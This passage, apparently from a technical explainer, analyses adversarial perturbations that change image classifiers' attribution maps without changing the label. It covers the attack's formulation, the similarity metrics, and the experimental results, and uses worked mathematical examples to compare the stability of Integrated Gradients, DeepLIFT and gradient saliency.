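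This is only one way to define the robustness of attributions. *FAR* (2020), a general framework for attributional robustness, notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition, although most start from the idea that similar inputs should get similar attribution maps.

### The attack as a constrained search

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{D}\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

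Here I(x) is the attribution for the image x, δ is the perturbation, and 𝒟 measures how much the attribution has changed. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε is the budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets each value move by about 3% of its range. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this norm because it tightly controls how much any one feature can change. It still lets the attacker alter every pixel.

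Before two attributions are compared, each score is replaced by its absolute value and divided by the sum of the absolute values, so that the scores for each image sum to 1. An attack therefore can't succeed by making the whole map fainter. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. If a pixel's share goes from +0.2 to −0.2, it has turned from evidence for the class into evidence against it, but its normalised score is still 0.2.

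The attacker needs a quantity that responds smoothly to the pixels. The number of top pixels that stay on top changes in whole steps and gives the search no direction to follow, so Ghorbani and colleagues use three substitutes, one for each version of the attack:

$$D(x_t, x) = \begin{cases} -\sum_{i \in B} I(x)_i & \text{for the top-}k\text{ attack} \\ \|C(x) - C(x_t)\|_2 & \text{for the mass-center attack} \\ \sum_{i \in A} I(x)_i & \text{for the targeted attack} \end{cases}$$

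In these formulas, x_t is the original image and x is the altered one.

The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that scored highest in the original image. Since all the scores sum to 1, whatever these pixels lose goes to other pixels, but the attacker doesn't choose which. The mass-center attack moves the average pixel position, weighted by the scores, as far as possible from its original position. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this quantity because the center of mass often captures the user's attention. The targeted attack, which they added after the workshop version, concentrates the scores in a region the attacker picks in advance, but doesn't control the pattern they form there.

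All three versions use the same search. At each step, the algorithm computes how D changes with each pixel value and moves each value by 0.5 in the direction that increases D. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the algorithm returns it to the limit. The algorithm uses the label only after 300 steps, when it picks the image with the largest D among those that still have the original label.

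For ReLU networks, Ghorbani and colleagues ran this search on the softplus copy described in the first section.

As a control, they also randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel of each image. This random-sign perturbation uses the full budget everywhere, so no attack can change any pixel by more. If an attack does more damage than the control, the reason must be the direction of its changes, not their size.

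### Top-k intersection, rank correlation and center shift

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the attributions before and after each perturbation with three measures. A row of five pixels is enough to show how they work:

| Pixel position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score after | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that are still among the top k after the perturbation. With k = 2, the top pixels are 1 and 2 before the perturbation and 5 and 2 after it. Only pixel 2 remains, so the intersection is 50%.

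Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ordering. It is 1 when two attributions rank the features identically, around 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the change in rank of feature i and n is the number of features. The ranks go from (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) to (4, 2, 5, 3, 1), so the squared changes are 9, 0, 4, 1 and 16, which sum to 30. The correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

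Center shift is the distance the center of mass moves. Before the perturbation, the center is at 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.10. Afterwards it is at 3.45, so the shift is 1.35 pixels. In a real image, the center has horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the shift is the straight-line distance between the two positions.

These measures can disagree widely. If the high scores form a line one pixel wide and the line moves over by one pixel, the top-k intersection may drop to zero, although the center moves by only one pixel and a person would hardly notice the difference. If the scores instead spread equally from the middle of the picture to its left and right edges, the center stays where it was although the map looks very different. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that top-k intersection and rank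 correlation may penalise changes unfairly and so make attributions look less robust than they are. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of the three measures, center shift agreed best with their subjective impression of how much a map had changed.

Later researchers reused the attack with slightly different measures. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) replaces Spearman's correlation with Kendall's, and sets k at 100 for digits, clothing and traffic signs and at 1,000 for photographs of flowers. Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of features keep their order. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the proportion of pairs that do, which is 0.3 in the five-pixel example, where 3 of the 10 pairs keep their order. The usual version subtracts the proportion of reversed pairs, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Spearman's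 correlation for the same data is −0.5. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) reports medians over the test images. Numbers from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the attack is the same.

### Networks, settings and results

The experiment used two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which consists of colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The settings that differed between them were as follows:

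| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 512, all correctly classified | 750 |
| Network | SqueezeNet, already trained | Their own convolutional network, 73% accuracy |
| Baseline for IG and DeepLIFT | Mean colour (one value per channel) | Mean image (one value per pixel) |
| k for top-k intersection | 1,000 | 100 |

SqueezeNet is a network designed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with a fiftieth of the parameters. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers followed by a layer of 1,024 units. On both datasets, IG used 100 points along its path, and the budgets were 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels.

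On ImageNet, random noise with a budget of 8 left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000 on average, with each of the three methods. An image of the size that SqueezeNet takes has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. This suggests that a reader can't rely much on individual pixels or small groups of them, even when nobody has tampered with the image, but that the broad region a map highlights is more stable.

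The attacks changed the attributions far more than the noise did. Ghorbani and colleagues report significant changes with a budget of only 2. In their examples with a budget of 8, the mass-center attack moved the high scores to parts of the picture a person would not consider relevant, without changing the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the top-k and mass-center attacks had similar effects on rank correlation and top-k intersection, and the mass-center attack moved the center of mass furthest, as expected.

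IG was the most resistant of the three methods to these attacks on all three measures and both datasets. Readers can only estimate the size of its lead by eye, because Ghorbani and colleagues plot the results as curves against the budget and give no table of values.

The CIFAR-10 attributions were harder to change than the ImageNet ones. This fits the researchers' analysis of input curvature, in which high-dimensional inputs tend to be more fragile.

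Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on Deep Taylor Decomposition with 100 ImageNet images, to show that it works on a method that doesn't use gradients directly. They also attacked influence functions, which score training examples instead of input features, on a network that told roses from sunflowers. After a single-step perturbation with a budget of 8, on average only two of the five originally most influential training images stayed in the top five.

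### Whether the hardest method to attack is the most robust

An attack may miss the most harmful perturbation, so the change it finds is only a lower bound on the largest change possible within the budget. A large change in a saliency map proves that the map is unstable at that image, but a small change in an IG map does not prove stability, because the search may have missed a larger one. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) similarly notes that training a network to resist attribution attacks does not guarantee protection against every perturbation within the budget. Showing that IG is more stable in the worst case would require an upper bound on how much its attributions can change.

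The search may be harder for IG because its attribution averages gradients at 100 points between the baseline and the image. Changing the image moves all of these points at once, so a change that helps the attacker at one point may hurt at another. Ghorbani and colleagues nevertheless gave the attacks on all three methods 300 steps of the same size.

Researchers who study attacks on predictions have learned to distrust this kind of comparison. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many defences looked much more robust than they were, sometimes because the attack had too few iterations and sometimes because the defence hid the gradients that the attack relied on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of iterations to check whether the attack becomes more successful. Ghorbani and colleagues report results for 300 steps only. Running this check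 separately for each method would show whether IG's lead shrinks with a longer search.

The experiment's 300 steps are not obviously too few. A pixel that moves by 0.5 at each step reaches a limit of 8 after 16 steps, which leaves plenty of steps for changes of direction. For the same number of steps, the attack on IG also uses much more computation, because each step requires gradients at 100 points instead of one. The extra computation might put off a casual attacker, but it isn't much protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

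The random-sign control involves no search, so a weak optimiser can't explain why a method does well on it. But the only percentage Ghorbani and colleagues give for random noise is an upper limit of 30% for all three methods, so it can't be used to compare them.

#### The softplus copy

Searching on a softplus copy also makes the ranking less certain, because perturbations may lose more of their effect on the original network for one method than for another.

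Saliency maps depend on the substitute more than IG and DeepLIFT do. IG scores change with the pixel values even in a ReLU network, if only through the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. DeepLIFT's multipliers can change too. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0, the multiplier is 1/2 at x = 2 and 0.4 at x = 2.5, although the gradient is 0 at both points. An attacker targeting IG or DeepLIFT could therefore get some guidance from the original network.

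The same function also shows that softplus can copy some attributions better than others. At x = 2 with β = 1, the smooth copy gets the gradient wrong, but its IG score is exactly 1, the same as on the ReLU version:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(1) - \mathrm{softplus}(-1) = 1.313 - 0.313 = 1$$

The match is exact because the input lies as far past the corner as the baseline lies before it. With other inputs, the errors would cancel only partly. If averaging along a path also reduces the copying error in real networks, perturbations found on the softplus copy should transfer to the original network more reliably for IG than for saliency. That would help the attack on IG, making IG's lead more impressive. One toy function isn't proof, but it suggests that the softplus copy is a poor explanation for why IG came out ahead.

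It is also possible to avoid the substitute. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compute attributions for the log-probability of a class instead of its score:

$$\ln P_c = S_c - \ln \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

They do this mainly to connect attributions with the theory of training. A useful side effect is that the second derivatives are generally not zero in a ReLU network, because the second term curves even where every class score is linear in the input. But this curvature comes only from the competition between classes, and the attacker still can't use it to find where the next linear region begins. Mehrpanah and colleagues also note that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, use a smooth activation by default, and an attacker can search on them directly.

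#### The factor that saliency lacks

Unlike gradient saliency, IG and DeepLIFT multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. An attacker limited to small perturbations can hardly change this difference for a pixel that is far from its baseline value, which helps keep the ranking stable.

Suppose two pixels differ from the baseline by 100 and 10 levels and have gradients of 2 and 1. Saliency ranks the first pixel higher, but an attack that changes the gradients to 1 and 2 reverses the ranking. The products of gradient and difference are 200 and 10 before the attack. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, the larger difference can fall only to 92 and the smaller one can rise only to 18. The products are then 92 and 36, so their ranking stays the same. The same argument applies to IG, with the averaged gradient in place of the gradient, and to DeepLIFT, with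 the multiplier.

The factor can also help the attacker. A pixel that differs from the baseline by 2 levels can differ by 10 after the attack, which multiplies its score by five if the gradient stays the same. But such pixels usually start with low scores, so this has less effect on the top of the ranking.

Some of IG's lead over saliency may therefore not come from averaging gradients along a path. A control that multiplied the plain gradient by the input minus the baseline would have separated the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one. This multiplication can't by itself explain IG's lead over DeepLIFT, because both methods used it with the same baselines. The comparison with DeepLIFT is therefore better evidence for something specific to IG, whether that is greater stability or a harder search.

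Stability that comes from the factor also has limited value. A map that showed only each pixel's distance from the baseline would barely change under any attack with a budget of 8, but it would be useless as an explanation because it would be the same for every network.

#### Two networks and three methods

Both networks in the experiment were convolutional image classifiers. One was a compact model, and the other was wrong on about a quarter of its test images. The methods may rank differently on other networks.

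The results of Kiourti and colleagues make this a serious concern. They trained two versions of a CIFAR-10 network. One reached 83.9% accuracy, and the other, trained for only one or two passes through the training data, reached 56.9%. For each attribution method they computed sensitivity, which compares the attribution for an image with those for nearby training images that have the same predicted class. IG was the least stable method tested on the better network and the fourth most stable on the worse one, so the amount of training can be enough to change the order of the methods. This does not directly contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, because sensitivity involves no attack and measures distances between scores instead of changes in rank.

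Kiourti and colleagues argue that tests based on attacks don't separate the attribution method's weaknesses from the network's. I think this objection is weaker when all the methods explain the same network, because the network's weaknesses are the same for all of them. It matters more when someone applies the ranking to another network.

Kiourti and colleagues also object that Ghorbani and colleagues require the label to stay the same but let the class score change. An accurate attribution may have to change with that score. Kiourti and colleagues would therefore count two inputs as similar only if the predicted class's logit is also similar. In their own examples, however, they let the logit differ by up to 5. This is a loose limit, because an increase of 5 in one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

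Ghorbani and colleagues still count IG among the methods that their attacks can manipulate. They write in the abstract that in all cases the attacks can produce "dramatically different interpretations without changing the label". One of the paper's three opening examples is an IG map that the mass-center attack, with a budget of 8, shifted away from the relevant part of the picture.

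## Why averaging gradients along a path can reduce the effect of a perturbation

In the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, Integrated Gradients (IG) was harder to attack than DeepLIFT or gradient saliency. A natural explanation, which holds for some functions but not others, is that IG averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. A small change to the image can reverse the gradient there but barely change most of the gradients along the path. A little calculus shows which functions this explanation holds for.

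### How a perturbation changes the gradient

Ghorbani and colleagues start from a first-order approximation. If the input moves from x to x + δ, the gradient changes by

$$\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta$$

where H is the Hessian at x. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, turn this into a limit: to first order, no perturbation of Euclidean length r can change the gradient by more than r times the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its saliency map is the same for every input and nobody can attack it.

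The simplest nonlinear model that Ghorbani and colleagues analyse passes one weighted sum through one nonlinearity, F(x) = φ(w·x). Its gradient is φ′(w·x)w, and its Hessian is φ″(w·x)wwᵀ. The relative change in the score of feature i is therefore

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{\partial_i F(x)} = (w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{\varphi''(w\cdot x)}{\varphi'(w\cdot x)}$$

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε has the largest effect by changing every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Then w·δ = ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that preprocessing and training keep the Euclidean lengths of x and w roughly fixed, so the ratio φ″/φ′ doesn't grow with the number of features, but ‖w‖₁ does. If w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, each weight is 1/√d in size and ‖w‖₁ = √d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has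 49 times as many values as one of 32 × 32, so the same budget per pixel would have √49 = 7 times the effect.

This one-unit model explains why gradients in high dimensions are easy to stretch or shrink, but not how a perturbation can rearrange a saliency map. The gradient always points along w and only its length changes, so the right-hand side of the formula is the same for every feature. The saliency map therefore never changes after the normalisation used in the attack experiment. Rearranging a map takes at least two units with different weights.

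Their appendix treats that case. For F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x), the change in the gradient is

$$H\delta = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\,w_j$$

Each unit now responds by a different amount, so the balance between the weight vectors shifts. If these vectors are orthogonal, the perturbation of a given length that most changes the gradient affects only the unit with the largest |vⱼφ″(wⱼ·x)|·‖wⱼ‖². The output rises fastest along the gradient, which generally mixes all the units. An attacker can therefore change the map a good deal while changing the output relatively little. This isn't possible in the one-unit model, because the same perturbation most changes both the gradient and the output.

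Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the saliency map fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network retrained with softplus. They present the result as evidence that the two directions can be orthogonal. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually lie within about 2 degrees of a right angle. The finding therefore rules out a close link between the two directions, which is what an attacker needs, but unrelated directions would also be nearly orthogonal.

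### The same expansion for Integrated Gradients

When the input moves by δ and the baseline x′ stays put, the whole path swings. The point at fraction α of the way, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), moves by αδ. Expanding the IG formula to first order gives

$$\Delta\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \delta_i\int_0^1 \partial_i F(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha \;+\; (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\big(H(\gamma(\alpha))\,\delta\big)_i\,d\alpha$$

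The first term comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which changes by δᵢ. The second comes from the gradients and contains the same product Hδ as the expansion for saliency, except that the Hessian is averaged over the path instead of evaluated at x. The weight α also reduces the contribution of points near the baseline, which the perturbation hardly moves.

Dividing by the score itself gives the relative change:

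$$\frac{\Delta\mathrm{IG}_i}{\mathrm{IG}_i} \approx \frac{\delta_i}{x_i-x'_i} + \frac{\int_0^1 \alpha\,(H\delta)_i\,d\alpha}{\int_0^1 \partial_i F\,d\alpha}$$

For the one-unit model the integrals have a closed form. With s = w·x and s′ = w·x′, the second fraction becomes

$$(w\cdot\delta)\left[\frac{\varphi'(s)}{\varphi(s)-\varphi(s')}-\frac{1}{s-s'}\right]$$

The factor w·δ also appeared for saliency, so averaging doesn't remove the growth with dimension, but it can shrink the term that multiplies w·δ. For a sigmoid with s = 2 and s′ = 0, the bracket is about −0.22, whereas φ″/φ′, its counterpart for saliency, is about −0.76. At s = 2 the sigmoid is levelling off, so its slope is small and falls quickly relative to its size. The path also covers the steep part near 0, which keeps the average slope larger and steadier.

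However, saliency is more robust than IG in the one-unit model under the experiment's normalised measures. The normalised saliency map is constant, while the normalised IG map can change because δᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) differs between features. The measured ranking must therefore depend on something this model lacks.

### What the worst-case bounds allow

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, bound the change in both attributions for the same one-unit model. Let M be the largest slope of φ in absolute value and K the largest second derivative. Then

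$$\|\Delta\,\mathrm{gradient}\| \le K\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$$

$$\|\Delta\,\mathrm{IG}\| \le \Big(M\|w\| + \tfrac12 K\|w\|^2\,\|x-x'\|\Big)\|\delta\|$$

The bound for IG has a slope term that the gradient's bound lacks, and its curvature term grows with the distance to the baseline. Once that distance reaches 2, the IG bound is larger for any nonlinearity. For a sigmoid, the maximum slope M is 0.25 and the maximum curvature K is about 0.096. If w has length 1 and the baseline is 10 away, the bound per unit of perturbation is 0.096 for the gradient and 0.73 for IG. Bhusal and colleagues call the dependence on the baseline benign.

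The two numbers are awkward to compare because a gradient measures output per unit of input, while an IG score measures output. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255, and adjusting the network to match, divides every gradient by 255 but does not change the IG scores. Dividing each IG score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the average gradient, which is a fairer comparison. By the expansion above, the average gradient changes by at most ½K‖w‖²‖δ‖, half the bound for saliency, because points on the path move half as far as the input on average.

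A worst-case argument therefore gives at most a factor of 2, and even this assumes the same maximum curvature everywhere. Saliency depends only on the curvature close to the input, while IG depends on the curvature along the whole path, which may be much higher in places.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) examines how much a map depends on the training of the network, so its theorems don't cover input perturbations. But there, too, integrating the gradients gives no better upper bound than using the plain gradient, and the paper attributes this to the multiplication by the input difference.

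The bounds are harder to use for deeper networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, derive a bound of the same form for one part of the change in a modified version of IG. The bound is a slope constant plus half the path length times a curvature constant, and they note that these constants generally can't be computed for deep networks. A ReLU network has no curvature constant because its gradient jumps, so they analyse a copy of the network smoothed with Gaussian noise of width σ. The copy's curvature constant is of the order of 1/σ, so the bound grows without limit as σ shrinks and the copy approaches the real network.

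Ghorbani and colleagues also sketch an upper bound for deep networks by multiplying one term per layer. Their derivation assumes that the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions is the product of their constants. This is false in general. For example, the function x has Lipschitz constant 1, but x·x has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line. They describe the calculation as only suggestive, since such bounds are rarely tight.

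None of these bounds guarantees IG more than a modest advantage. A large advantage must come from how the curvature is spread along the path. The curvature may be concentrated in a short stretch, so that averaging dilutes its effect, or it may have opposite signs in different places and cancel.

### Fluctuations that cancel

One feature is enough to show cancellation. Let

$$F(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$$

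with a baseline of 0. The graph is a straight line with a ripple too small to see, but the gradient is 1 + cos(100x), which swings between 0 and 2. Between x = 1.005 and x = 1.037 it falls from 2 to 0. The IG score is F(x) − F(0), which goes from 1.005 to 1.037. The smooth-network bound of Lundstrom and colleagues would have allowed it to change by about 1.7, more than 50 times the actual change, because the bound treats every ripple as if it pushed the score the same way.

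Completeness forces the ripples to cancel when there is a single feature, but with several features it forces them to cancel only in the sum of the scores. They may not cancel in an individual score, because (Hδ)ᵢ may keep the same sign all the way from the baseline to the input.

Real networks seem to lie in between. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested, including IG, predicted the signs of contributions poorly and gave maps full of high-frequency noise. Lundstrom and colleagues report that researchers generally attribute such noise in IG maps to sharp fluctuations of the gradient. They also cite earlier work that traced it to noise accumulating along the path. Myana and colleagues write that integration averages out some of the fluctuations but not all.

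Myana and colleagues also followed a network's output along the path for 100 ImageNet images. The output tended to stay flat at first, then change rapidly, and then level off, and the gradients had noisier spikes over the flat stretches than where the output changed. The image is at the end of the final flat stretch, so saliency uses the gradient from one of the noisier places, while IG also includes gradients from where the output changes. This resembles the sigmoid at s = 2 and would help explain why small perturbations of a typical photograph affect IG less than saliency.

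### When the path crosses a ridge

In a ReLU network, all the curvature is at the borders between linear regions. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional network whose score surface has a ridge. Nearby inputs get similar attributions where the surface is smooth, but can get very different ones if they are on opposite sides of the ridge. Wang and colleagues point out that this also applies to IG, because the straight lines from the baseline to two such inputs can pass through different gradients. The size of the difference depends on where the baseline lies relative to the ridge.

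Consider first a ridge that the path reaches only at its end:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,\; 2x_2-1)$$

with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1.01, 0.99), the first argument is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.01), the second is larger and the gradient is (0, 2). Moving each feature by 0.02 has shifted all of the saliency from one feature to the other.

For the first input, x₁ is larger than 2x₂ − 1 along the whole path, and IG gives (1.01, 0). For the second, the two arguments are equal when 0.99α = 2.02α − 1, at α = 0.971. The gradient is (1, 0) up to that point and (0, 2) on the remaining 2.9% of the path. The scores are 0.99 × 0.971 = 0.961 and 1.01 × 2 × 0.029 = 0.059. They sum to 1.02, the output, as completeness requires. The gradient at the input changes from (1, 0) to (0, 2) between the two cases, but the share of the IG attribution assigned to x₂ rises only from 0 to about 6%.

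Now remove the 2 and the −1:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

If the input changes from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00), the output stays at 1.00, so checking the prediction would not reveal the change. After the baseline, x₁ > x₂ everywhere on the first path and IG gives (1.00, 0), while x₂ > x₁ everywhere on the second and IG gives (0, 1.00). Averaging doesn't help here because the ridge x₁ = x₂ runs through the baseline, so the entire path after it moves to the other side. A smaller step across the ridge would have the same effect, which is how IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous on networks with ReLU or max functions, as Lundstrom and colleagues proved.

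Moving the baseline to (0.5, 0) changes the result. The first path still stays on the x₁ side, and IG gives (0.50, 0). The second path crosses the ridge at α = 0.98, and IG gives (0.48, 0.02).

| Function | Baseline | Gradient before and after | IG before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, 2x₂ − 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) → (0, 2) | (1.01, 0) → (0.961, 0.059) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | (1.00, 0) → (0, 1.00) |
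| max(x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) → (0, 1) | (0.50, 0) → (0.48, 0.02) |

One formula covers all three rows. Let r be the difference between the two arguments of the max, which is zero on the ridge. When the input and the baseline lie on opposite sides, the share of the path on the input's side is

$$\frac{|r(x)|}{|r(x)|+|r(x')|}$$

The share is 0.03/1.03, or 2.9%, in the first row, 100% in the second, where r(x′) = 0, and 0.01/0.51, or 2.0%, in the third. The further the baseline is from the ridge, the more slowly the credit shifts after the input crosses it.

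A ridge can also cut the path somewhere in the middle. If the crossing is at α* and n is a vector perpendicular to the ridge, a small perturbation δ moves the crossing by a fraction

$$\alpha^*\,\frac{|n\cdot\delta|}{|n\cdot(x-x')|}$$

of the path. This is the second term of the IG expansion again, with the Hessian concentrated in a spike at the ridge. The fraction is small when the path cuts across the ridge steeply and large when the path runs nearly parallel to it. In max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the path ran almost exactly along the ridge.

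In a ReLU network without bias terms, averaging gradients along a path from a baseline of zeros does not reduce the effect of a perturbation. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α and leaves the gradient the same, so every point on the path after the baseline has the same gradient as the input. IG then equals gradient times input, however many gradients it averages. Most networks have biases, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests that the benefit of averaging can depend on the size of the biases relative to the image.

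### DeepLIFT and IG on one hidden layer

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also uses average slopes, so it might share IG's stability. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods are equally stable because they give identical scores.

The proof is short. Let

$$F(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j), \qquad z_j = w_j\cdot x + b_j$$

and let z′ⱼ be the value of zⱼ at the baseline. Along the straight path, zⱼ moves in a straight line from z′ⱼ to its final value, because it is a linear function of the input. The average slope of the ReLU over the path is then

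$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}'\big(z'_j+\alpha(z_j-z'_j)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z'_j)}{z_j-z'_j} = m_j$$

which is the Rescale multiplier. (If zⱼ = z′ⱼ, both methods use the ordinary derivative.) Putting this into the IG formula gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\sum_j v_j\,m_j\,w_{ji}$$

and this is DeepLIFT's score for feature i. Nothing in the proof is special to ReLU, so it holds for any nonlinearity with a well-defined average slope.

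Both of the max functions fit this form. The first equals x₁ + ReLU(2x₂ − 1 − x₁), and a linear term such as x₁ does not affect the proof. At (0.99, 1.01) the input to the ReLU has gone from −1 to 0.03, so the multiplier is 0.03/1.03, the same 2.9% as before. When the functions are written this way, DeepLIFT, like IG, is robust to the perturbation in the first row of the table but not to the one in the second.

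*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) both prove that the two methods match layer by layer, so any difference between them must arise when layers combine.

Depth alone doesn't make DeepLIFT and IG differ, either. Ancona and colleagues proved results which imply that DeepLIFT reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network of any depth, provided the network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros. IG does too, by the scaling argument, so the two methods give the same attributions in these networks and are equally easy to attack.

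### Where DeepLIFT and IG part in deeper networks

A unit in the second hidden layer receives a value that has already passed through ReLUs. As the input moves along the straight path, that value no longer moves in a straight line: it can fall and come back. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends. The network g from the comparison of equivalent networks makes this concrete:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

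Along the path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the value entering the outer ReLU first drops from 0 to −1/3 and then climbs to 1. This dip keeps the outer ReLU off for the first half of the path, which lowers IG's average slope. The dip does not affect DeepLIFT's multipliers, so DeepLIFT gave x₁ a score of 2, while IG gave it 1.5.

Ignoring the middle of the path also affects DeepLIFT's stability. Suppose the input to g moves from (1.99, 1) to (2.01, 1), which takes the value entering the outer ReLU from −0.01 to 0.01. That value is 0 at the baseline, so DeepLIFT's multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 and its scores go from (0, 0) to (1.01, −1.00), although the output rises by only 0.01. On IG's path, the outer ReLU is active for only the last 1%, so the scores reach only (0.02, −0.01). On f, the equivalent network that subtracts 1 later, the outer value starts at −1 instead of 0, and DeepLIFT gives the same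 scores as IG. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can therefore change DeepLIFT's stability as well as its scores.

It would be tempting to conclude that IG is always at least as stable as DeepLIFT, but a second network has the opposite behaviour:

$$k(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-4x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-3)\big)$$

Along a path from (0, 0) to a point near (1, 1), the value entering the outer ReLU starts at 1, falls almost to 0, stays there for about half the path, and climbs back to about 1. On the middle stretch it equals x₁ − x₂. For the input (1.01, 1), this difference is slightly positive and the outer ReLU stays on throughout. For (0.99, 1), it is slightly negative, so the ReLU switches off for about half the path and IG loses the contributions from that half. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the path, where the ReLU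 is on for both inputs, so its attributions hardly change. The gradient at the input also hardly changes.

| Network and change of input | Gradient | IG | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, (1.99, 1) → (2.01, 1) | (0, 0) → (1, −1) | (0, 0) → (0.02, −0.01) | (0, 0) → (1.01, −1.00) |
| k, (1.01, 1) → (0.99, 1) | (5, −1) → (5, −1) | (1.05, −1.00) → (0.44, −0.49) | (1.05, −1.00) → (0.95, −1.00) |

These are raw scores, but the large changes would also appear in normalised scores if a third feature contributed a constant 1 to the output.

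IG is the most stable of the three methods on g and the least stable on k. It is therefore impossible to prove that IG is more stable than DeepLIFT, or than saliency, on every ReLU network. Any explanation of the measured ranking has to involve properties of the networks that training produces.

The evidence on trained networks mostly concerns how similar IG and DeepLIFT attributions are at a single input. Ancona and colleagues tested the methods on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and film reviews. For about 1,000 inputs per dataset, they set 100 random groups of features to zero at each group size and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of the group's attribution scores. IG and DeepLIFT behaved very similarly except on an LSTM, a recurrent network whose multiplicative gates can break DeepLIFT's completeness. The test compares each method with the network's output, not the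 two maps with each other, so it is indirect evidence that the maps agree.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats that the two methods give highly similar scores on most models, but it relies on Ancona and colleagues for the exception and doesn't measure the gap. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar stability. On k, DeepLIFT and IG agree exactly at (1.01, 1) but differ widely at (0.99, 1), where one feature is 0.02 lower.

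None of these works derives the gap that Ghorbani and colleagues measured between IG and DeepLIFT. Their Hessian analysis covers the plain gradient, Bhusal and colleagues add an analysis of IG for a single unit, and Ancona and colleagues and the two Taylor papers compare scores at a fixed input without analyzing how the scores change. A theory of the gap would need to establish how often hidden units in trained networks behave like the outer ReLU of g, which is close to its corner at the baseline, and how often they behave like the outer ReLU of k, which is close to its corner for a long stretch of the path. It would also have to separate this effect from the possibility that the attack's search was less effective against IG.

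## Perturbations that produce a chosen attribution map

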